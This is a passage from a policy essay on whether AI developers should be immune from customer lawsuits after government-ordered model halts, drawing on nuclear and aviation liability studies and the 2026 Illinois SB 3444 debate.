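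In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) modelled when a US reactor owner trying to maximise its income would install new safety systems. Regulators had required these systems after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 but set no common deadline. The economists varied the amount that every owner would have to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor.

| Maximum contribution per reactor | Discount for installing the system | Time until installation |
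|---|---|---|
| $5M | None | 3.81 years |
| $65M | None | 3.58 years |
| $65M | 30% | 1.65 years |

Raising the contribution thirteenfold made the owner act less than three months sooner, while the discount cut the wait by more than half. The discount worked better because it depended on the owner's own behaviour. These results come from a model with assumed accident probabilities and costs, so the exact dates deserve little weight. By the same reasoning, though, if Congress charged AI developers a levy to fund compensation for halts, it should charge the careful ones less. According to PPC Land (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI has suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, partly because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

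#### A halt is a cost of carelessness

The risk of a halt can make developers more careful. If a developer skips an obvious test and the government stops its model a month later, the halt is one consequence of skipping the test. A developer that expects this consequence will test more.

Even a careful developer can be ordered to halt, because officials may misread the evidence, respond to a danger nobody could have foreseen, or pause the whole industry after one company's accident. Making a developer pay its customers after such a halt does not lead it to build safer models, although it might lead it to sell fewer of them or write stricter contracts. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked the June jailbreak earlier, but it could not have learned from testing that an export-control letter was coming.

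#### Immunity removes part of the cost

The more likely a developer is to lose in court, the more immunity reduces its incentive to take care. Suppose the developer with 50 customers can buy a safety test that lowers its yearly chance of a 45-day halt from 5% to 2%. Without immunity, the halt would cost it $990 million in lost fees and expected damages, so the test would be worth about $30 million. With immunity, the halt would cost it $740 million in lost fees, and the test would be worth about $22 million. The developer would buy a $20 million test either way, but a $25 million test only without immunity.

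Immunity would make developers take less care, but the effect would be modest. Their standard contracts already exclude liability for lost profits caused by ordinary negligence, so immunity would change little for most of them.

Immunity would weaken the incentive to avoid a halt much more for a grossly negligent developer that expects to lose every case. Without immunity, the developer would owe customers $2.5 billion as well as losing $740 million in fees, so the same test would be worth about $97 million to it. Immunity would remove more than three-quarters of its financial reason to avoid a halt. The critics have a good point here, which Congress could address by letting a compensation fund recover money from a grossly negligent developer, as described earlier.

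The accident at Three Mile Island shows that a firm's own losses can far exceed its liability. Insurance pools paid roughly $71 million for claims and litigation, according to PPC Land. Dubin and Rothwell report that cleaning up the damaged reactor was expected to cost about $1 billion, and the owner also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. Even if nobody could have sued, the owner would have had a strong reason to avoid the accident. A halted developer is in a similar position because it loses sales, pays for idle machines and has to explain the halt to future customers. It also remains liable to anyone its model has injured.

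### Using an order to escape a bad contract

A developer may sometimes welcome a halt. Suppose it sold a bank two years of unlimited use at a fixed price, and the bank now uses the model so heavily that the developer loses $4 million a month. A 45-day halt would save the developer about $6 million, and immunity would stop the bank from claiming its lost profits.

But a halt order usually stops a model for everyone. A developer with 50 profitable customers would not give up $740 million in fees to save $6 million on one bad contract. The temptation is stronger when nearly all of an old model's customers are unprofitable, or when a developer built a model for one buyer. The developer might then exaggerate a flaw that it could have fixed in a day. The draft clause would let customers sue over a false report, but they would struggle to prove that an exaggerated one was misleading.

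Firms could gain more from a halt through their computing contracts. A 30-day halt of CoreWeave's service would let OpenAI out of its commitment, so if computing prices had fallen, OpenAI might prefer a six-week halt to a four-week one. The contract creates this incentive with or without immunity, so Congress would have to address it separately, for example by excluding the days of a government-ordered halt from the 30-day count.

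### Customers who prepare for a halt

Customers can also reduce the damage, for instance by buying a backup model. Suppose a customer faces a 4% yearly chance of a halt that would cost it $50 million, and a backup that would prevent the whole loss costs $1.5 million a year. If the customer bears the full loss, the backup saves it an average of $2 million a year and is worth buying. If the developer has to pay half the loss, the backup saves the customer an average of only $1 million a year, so the customer won't buy it.

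When two parties share a loss, each has too little reason to prevent it, because part of the benefit goes to the other. Economists call this double moral hazard. Moving the loss to the customer makes the customer more careful and the developer less careful.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studies a rare case where customers' response to a liability shield can be separated from manufacturers' response. In 1994 Congress barred product-liability suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The makers had designed these planes decades earlier and could no longer change them, so any change in accidents when a plane reached that age had to come mostly from its owners and pilots.

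Accidents fell by about 13.6% when aircraft owners lost the right to sue, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). In an earlier draft of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) found a fall of about 11%. They analysed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records of more than 210,000, covering 1982 to 2003, and compared planes of the same make and model while allowing for age, year of manufacture and general trends.

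They checked the result in several ways. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 also had about 11.6% fewer accidents after reaching that age. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no fall, which suggests that aging alone does not explain the drop. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a similar figure of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

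Owners seem to have changed how they flew. They retired more planes, flew much less at night, and were more likely to have had a recent inspection. The evidence on accidents is weaker. Only minor accidents fell, and by nearly 100%, a drop that Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought was too large to believe. The draft also estimates that the law prevented 58 deaths in a year, which is hard to reconcile with finding no fall in serious accidents.

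The study supports the idea that customers prepare better when they cannot pass on a loss. It does not show that developers would stay careful under immunity, because its design held the makers' care fixed. The comparison with a halt has other limits. A pilot who flies more carefully can prevent a crash, while a bank with a backup model can only reduce the harm from a halt. A pilot also risks dying, so it is striking that liability made any difference.

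Large AI customers already bear most of their lost profits under their contracts, so immunity would give them little new reason to prepare. A generous compensation fund could discourage preparation more by making backups seem unnecessary, which is another reason for a fund to leave large customers with part of the loss.

### Officials who do not have to pay

An official who orders a halt does not have to compensate the developer or its customers, and the Constitution very probably would not require it. The official may therefore halt a model on weak evidence, because people will blame them for allowing a disaster but may never know whether a halt was unnecessary.

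Immunity could make the problem of mistaken halt orders a little worse or a little better. A developer that no longer feared lawsuits from its customers might fight a mistaken order less hard, though lost revenue would still give it plenty of reason to object. Customers who could not sue the developer might complain to Congress about such orders instead, which could make officials more careful about issuing them.

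A duty to compensate would have a bigger effect, but it would discourage sound orders along with bad ones. If halting a model with a hundred large customers cost the department $200 million, an official might hesitate even with good evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen. Paying from general revenue rather than the department's own budget would reduce that hesitation, but it would also weaken the deterrent to bad orders.

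It would be better to make officials justify their orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the halt at an expedited hearing, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on how the department was using the power. These checks mainly burden an official with weak evidence, whereas compensation costs the same for a good order as for a bad one.

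### The Illinois bill that would have shielded developers

The most heated public argument over liability protection for AI developers in 2026 was about harm caused by their models. Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

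According to PPC Land, a critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency.

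In April, OpenAI backed a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits. If a developer's carelessness had let its model help someone release a pathogen that killed 150 people, the bill might have prevented the victims' families from suing the developer. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

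Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, said that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies doing highly dangerous work are typically liable regardless of their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

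Weil's main argument, reported by PPC Land, is that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. This is a strong argument against SB 3444, which would have removed the claims of people hurt by a catastrophe. It is much weaker against compliance immunity, under which the families of the 150 victims could still sue, but a company that lost sales because the government then switched off the model could not.

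Lior's objection applies better here. If Congress let customers sue a halted developer only for intentional wrongdoing, the customers would have the same difficulty proving intent. The required-act test avoids this problem because it does not depend on intent.

The public may not notice the distinction between the two immunities. Secure AI, an advocacy group, polled people in Illinois and reported that 90% opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to PPC Land. The group campaigns on the issue and its question was about liability in general, so the figure is weak evidence of what voters think about protection for obeying an order. But a politician who proposed that protection would have to explain quickly why it was different.

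OpenAI changed its public position within weeks. In May, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a Transformer report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because of its other provisions and had been silent on the safe harbor. Her account is hard to reconcile with Radice's statement, which praised the bill's approach and expressed no reservations about liability.

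OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which would require the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and submit to outside audits. SB 3444 was still in committee in early April, with a deadline of 24 April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Cunningham had by then conceded that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The legislature later passed an AI safety bill that both companies supported, according to WTVO's *Illinois passes comprehensive AI safety regulation with support from OpenAI, Anthropic*. That description fits SB 315 rather than SB 3444, which Anthropic had opposed.
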